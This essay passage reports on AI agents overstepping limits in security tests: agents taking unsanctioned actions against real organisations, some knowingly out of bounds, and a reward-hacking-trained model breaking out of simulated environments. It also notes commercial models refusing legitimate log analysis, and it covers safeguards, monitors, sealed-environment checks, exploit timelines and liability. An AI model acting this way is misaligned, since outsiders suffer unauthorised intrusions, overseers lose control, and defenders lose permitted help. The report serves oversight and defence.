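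The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

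AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law. A human tester would probably have refused to start without a list of permitted targets.

### Tests and ordinary use

These incidents all happened in tests in which models were asked to attack something, with some of the usual safeguards removed so that testers could see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and scaffold of its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its incidents. Both companies are judging their own products, but the safeguards probably do make some difference.

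Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents run at large scale. AISI's agents overstepped in about 8% of runs. If safeguards reduced that to 0.08%, a company that ran 10,000 audits would still expect about eight incidents. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different tests. Most audits also don't need the internet access that AISI allowed.

Security auditing also resembles these tests more than most office work does. Some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, which would otherwise block parts of their work. An audit can also be an impossible task. If the owner tells an agent to find a vulnerability in a library that has none, the agent is in much the same position as OpenAI's agents with their 198 unsolved tasks. GitHub's researchers deal with this by telling the model that finding nothing is acceptable.

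Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a task is solvable and to state which targets and actions are in scope. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the model turns out to have access, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and may lead the model to treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise.

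Clear instructions would probably have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents, and the company thinks so too. They might have helped less at OpenAI, where some agents knew they were out of bounds. Anthropic therefore also requires testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to use a monitor that can end the run.

Training may have contributed to these incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then put it in simulated versions of the incidents. The model tended to break out and attack simulated outsiders, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. This supports the idea that rewarding small cheats teaches a model to ignore larger limits, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

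### Who should have the most capable models

The owner can use the file that crashes the image decoder to find what to fix, but an attacker can also use it as a starting point. Security researchers call this dual use. Of the four tasks that Lbath and colleagues assess, only writing patches is mainly defensive, and even published patches can help attackers. For example, Mythos Preview built working attacks on browsers from public patches within hours.

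The argument for restricting such models is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company did not plan a general release but hoped to offer similar models widely once it had new safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

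The argument for wide access is that most defenders will never be on such a list, and that filters meant for attackers also block defenders. Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July intrusion. It needed a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the leading commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI's agents, meanwhile, had been working with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, though it doesn't oppose safeguards on commercial models.

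Restricting access to AI models has not kept the ability to build software attacks scarce for long. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete browser attacks in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. Lbath and colleagues estimate from twelve security benchmarks that open-weight models match the scores of closed ones about eight months later. They rate the evidence for access controls as weak because nobody has measured whether companies' identity checks reduce misuse.

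A lead of a few months can still be useful. If flaws were reported on the first day of a four-month lead, vendors as quick as those in the Zero Day Initiative's records would have fixes ready for slightly more than half of them by the end, though many users wouldn't have installed those fixes yet. A volunteer maintainer with a long backlog may gain very little from the lead.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

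If wide access to capable models helped attackers a lot, one might expect attacks to come sooner after a vulnerability is disclosed. Published measures of this delay seem to contradict each other.

| Measure | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Publication of the CVE record | Listing in the catalogue | Median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
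| Mandiant's time to exploit | Release of the patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
| Public attack code | Publication of the CVE record | First public code | Median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025 and 5 days in 2026 |

Lbath and colleagues calculated the first and third measures and cite Mandiant for the second. A negative time means that attackers exploited the flaw before the patch was released. A mean can't show how often something happens, so the −7 days doesn't support Czarniak's interpretation that vulnerabilities are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists". If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days but the median is three days.

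The measures also use different dates. Mandiant counts from the patch, which may come out before or after the CVE record. The government catalogue gives the date when officials listed a flaw, and the first attack may have happened earlier. Lbath and colleagues also counted only flaws listed within 90 days of their records, so very late attacks and attacks long before disclosure have little effect on their median. Both sets of figures can be right if the typical time to attack has stayed the same while a minority of flaws, unknown to their vendors, are attacked much earlier.

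Neither measure shows that language models have sped up attacks. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure happened before 2024, when models first began to find vulnerabilities in real software. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, though attackers have used them.

The steady median is weaker evidence for wide access than it looks. The 2026 figure covers records published up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3 came out. The median also measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws, not how many they exploit. If organisations disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same share of them just as quickly, the number of flaws under attack will double but the median won't change.

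The figures fit two explanations for why the pace of attacks hasn't changed. Supporters of restriction could say that the best models were hard to get, and opponents could say that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers might also be using agents in ways the catalogues don't record. For planning, it seems safest to assume that attackers already have capable models, as Lbath and colleagues advise.

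### Secrets that several people know

At the old rediscovery estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If agents raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be about 16%, and at 95% it would be about 52%. The 50% and 95% rates are hypothetical because nobody has published a reliable new estimate. All three results depend on the rate staying constant through the year.

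If another honest researcher rediscovers a flaw during the embargo, the maintainer loses some time, but if an attacker does, the attacker and a few insiders may be the only people who know about the danger until the embargo ends. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, within six weeks. Attackers were trying to exploit it before the embargo ended. Lbath and colleagues list coordinating such duplicate discoveries as an open problem.

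An attacker may be able to learn of the flaw from public clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into a working attack. Open-source projects usually work in public, so a correction to the image library's memory calculation could be visible for weeks before the release that contains it. An attacker's agent could read every public change and check whether it fixes a security flaw.

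Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster, which would help with both kinds of leak. But a shorter embargo without a faster fix just gives everyone the details sooner. At a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would lower the chance of a collision from about 16% to 6%. If the fix still took 100 days, though, attackers would have the published details for 70 days before a patch was available. A short deadline makes sense for a flaw that many people's agents are likely to find, and for maintainers who can meet it. A project could also prepare its fix privately and publish it with the release, which would at least remove the most obvious clue.

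### Who answers for the damage

In the 2024 Air Canada case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, but its decisions don't bind other courts. The customer in that case had also relied on information from the airline's own website. Hugging Face had no part in the test and hadn't relied on anything OpenAI's agents told it, so a claim would need some other basis, such as carelessness.

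Criminal law is hard to apply to these incidents. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they know that the access is unauthorised. An agent isn't a person in law, and the published accounts don't suggest that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic knew at the time that their agents were inside another organisation's systems. A human tester who had done the same things with the knowledge that some of the agents expressed in their reasoning could have faced prosecution.

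A civil negligence claim would probably depend on what the operator should have foreseen and done, so the May warnings that OpenAI missed would matter a great deal. Anthropic's position is different because the misunderstanding involved a contractor, and a court might have to divide the blame between them. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible engineering but doesn't settle liability.

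According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. Their 91-page report therefore can't settle who should have acted on the warnings in May, which may be the most important question about OpenAI's responsibility. Anthropic has said it also plans an independent review by METR.

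If the image library's agent had uploaded a dangerous profile to the supplier's server, the supplier would most likely have complained to the library's owner first, because she chose the task and ran the agent. Whether she could pass some of the cost on to the company that supplied the agent would depend on its terms of service and the local law. She would have a stronger case if she could show that she had forbidden the agent to contact other systems and had taken reasonable steps to enforce that. Czarniak recommends linking every agent's account to a named person and logging everything the agent does. The log would help the supplier find out what had happened to its server.
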